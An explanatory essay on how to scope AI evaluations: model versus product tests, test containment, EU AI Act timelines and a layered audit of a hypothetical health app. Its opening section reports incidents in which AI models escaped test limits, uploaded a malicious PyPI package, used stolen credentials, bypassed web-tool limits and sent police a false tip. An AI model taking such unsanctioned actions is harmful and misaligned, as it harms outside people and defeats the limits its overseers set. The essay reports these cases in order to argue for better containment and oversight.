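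Four of the incidents Anthropic investigated occurred in cybersecurity exercises. The testers told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

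The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its own exercise to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that October, describes milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions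 on US government websites* (2026) reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

These incidents are a strong reason for containment but a weak reason to avoid product tests in particular. The cybersecurity exercises were more dangerous because the testers had switched off safeguards that are part of Anthropic's released products. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth and found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked all three, and that the safeguards in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

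Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents occurred in evaluations it regularly runs before release, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would have come too late. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) objects that many proposed rules don't address the realities of creating powerful AI safely.

Lu recommends putting the test environment inside a second barrier that stays closed even when testers relax the controls inside. A simulated website or database between the two barriers lets testers observe what an escaped agent does. Someone should also use an independent record of the network traffic to confirm that the outer barrier blocks a test connection. That check might have caught the misconfiguration in the cybersecurity exercises. Testers should also take care when stopping a test, because the agent may have scheduled tasks or started programs that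 keep running after the agent stops.

Anthropic has added a classifier as a further safeguard. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries aggressively to escape, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Simulation makes the results harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world.

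Tests for trackers, by contrast, need the live internet, because evaluators can't learn from a simulated advertising server what the real one receives. A person or a fixed script can run these tests instead of an agent that is free to choose its own actions, typing invented details into a test account and recording the traffic with little risk to anyone else. Evaluators can therefore test for trackers on the live product and test dangerous actions in a copy with simulated services.

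### What current rules test

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces the Act's original timetable. The first bans on certain uses of AI systems applied from February 2025, the chapter on models from August 2025, and fines under that chapter from August 2026.

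In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The timetable is now:

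| Rule | Unit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain harmful practices | System | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Model | August 2, 2025 |
| Ban on making sexual images of children, or intimate images without consent | System | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | System | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as some medical devices | System | August 2, 2028 |

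Ana's app might count as a medical device, depending on what its maker intends it to do. If so, the company behind the model already has duties under the Act, but the main duties for the app don't take effect for more than a year and a half. Most ordinary chatbots aren't high-risk systems, so the app duties won't apply to them. EU privacy law already covers the exposure of their users' data, whether or not the product contains AI.

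The ban on intimate images applies to the whole product but doesn't specify where a company must fix it. It covers systems intended to make such images, and systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Some of the safeguards the regulation lists change the model, such as cleaning training data and training the model to refuse. Others change the software around it, such as filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. A company can use any combination that demonstrably works, which is close to O'Keefe's position. Applying this approach to Grok would mean checking the public account on X, the app and the website, because a restriction on one did not cover the others.

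The United States has guidance instead of a comparable law. Encarnación and colleagues cite draft guidelines on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released in January 2026. Such benchmarks are mainly suited to claims about models. Encarnación and colleagues want safety evaluations to account for how users reach the model, whether web search is on and how much repeated answers vary. Benchmarks that did this would show more about the answers a product gives its users, but would still not cover where the users' data goes.

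### The claim should determine the unit

Much of the disagreement disappears once an evaluator writes down what the test is supposed to prove. "This model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon" is a claim about every product that might use the model, so the evaluator should test the model with the best available tools and without a product's safeguards. "This app doesn't send your chats to advertisers" is a claim about one product, and testing the model can't support it. To show that the shared database caused the deletion, the evaluator needs to compare the setup with an otherwise identical one that has separate databases.

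Even a careful evaluation can be hard to use if it doesn't clearly define what it covers. In its safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The outside reviewers could not tell whether "model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

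A claim that a model is unable to do something has to specify which systems the model can access, because that access affects whether the claim holds. DeepMind assumed that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers responded with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty new code sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. The software needed no stealth to cause this loss, because it had access to the market and the ordinary controls failed.

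Test results for one system, such as a model, can sometimes support a claim about another, such as a product built on it, but only with an extra argument. If a model fails at a dangerous task even with excellent tools, a product with weaker tools will probably fail too. But a model that answers medical questions correctly in a benchmark may still answer wrongly in an app that drops old messages. Using the benchmark result as evidence about the app requires showing that the app gives the model the same facts.

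If the claim determines what evaluators test, a company could choose a narrow claim it can easily prove, such as "our model passed a privacy benchmark", and let customers assume the app is private. A regulator, an app store or a large customer should therefore specify the claim before the test begins.

### A layered evaluation

Evaluators could combine both kinds of test by examining the model once and adding a set of checks for each product:

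| Part | Who does it | When to repeat it | What the report may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | The model's developer and an independent institute | When the weights change | What the model did in the stated setups |
| SDK inventory | The product's maker, with an auditor checking it | Every release | Which outside code the auditor found |
| Seeded prompts with traffic capture | An independent auditor | Every release and every few months | Which recipients got the test data from the client |
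| Storage-access checks | The maker, or an auditor with its permission | When storage or sharing changes | Whether test accounts or strangers could read the test chats |
| Permissions review | The maker and, for agents, the customer | When a tool or integration changes | What the product could read, send, change or delete |
| Matched controls | The maker or researchers | When the cause is in doubt | Whether one part changed the result |

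Suppose an auditor tests version 4.2 of Ana's app. The maker lists the app's SDKs, and the auditor checks the list against the app's code and the servers the app contacts. This check matters because a maker can be honestly mistaken, as the developer of Hots&Cots was about the Huawei code.

Next, the auditor creates an account for an invented patient and asks Ana's question with a made-up word added. The auditor should also reopen an earlier chat and use any private mode, since some websites leaked titles only when the user reopened an old chat. The auditor then searches the traffic for the made-up word and the patient's email address, including encoded and hashed forms. The same session can test the answers. If the patient mentions lithium in an old chat and later asks about ibuprofen, the auditor learns whether the scaffold kept the mention of lithium, which the model needs to answer the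 question.

To test storage, the auditor tries to open the patient's chat from a second account, and also without logging in. Both accounts belong to the auditor, so the test needn't expose anyone else's messages. If another person's chat appears anyway, the auditor should stop and tell the maker.

The permissions review covers what the app could do, including actions it never takes during the test. Ana's app needs to add reminders to her calendar, but it may also have permission to delete appointments. The reviewer should check whether the software enforces each limit or the limit is only an instruction to the model, as the code freeze at Replit was.

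If the made-up word reaches an advertising company, the maker can build a copy of the app without the suspected SDK and repeat the session. The SDK is almost certainly a cause if the word leaks in ten of ten sessions with it and in none of ten without it. Swapping the model in another copy would show whether the model also contributed to the leak.

A clean result needs more caution. If none of 30 sessions leaks anything, the true leak rate p could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, found by solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05. The calculation also assumes that the sessions resemble real use, so if the auditor never uploads a photograph, the result doesn't show whether sessions with photographs leak.

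Independent testing matters most where a company would rather not find a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer has little reason to build the best possible attack on its own model, because it might then have to admit releasing something dangerous. They want third parties to lead this work but warn that funding can also influence what third parties look for. Security firms that sell audits have an interest in alarming results, so auditors should publish their test scripts and let others repeat the tests.

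For Ana's app, a report could fairly state, "In 30 sessions with version 4.2 on Android, we found no test data going from the phone to an advertising company." Before the report could state that the app keeps chats private, someone would also have to examine the maker's servers and the companies that receive data from them.
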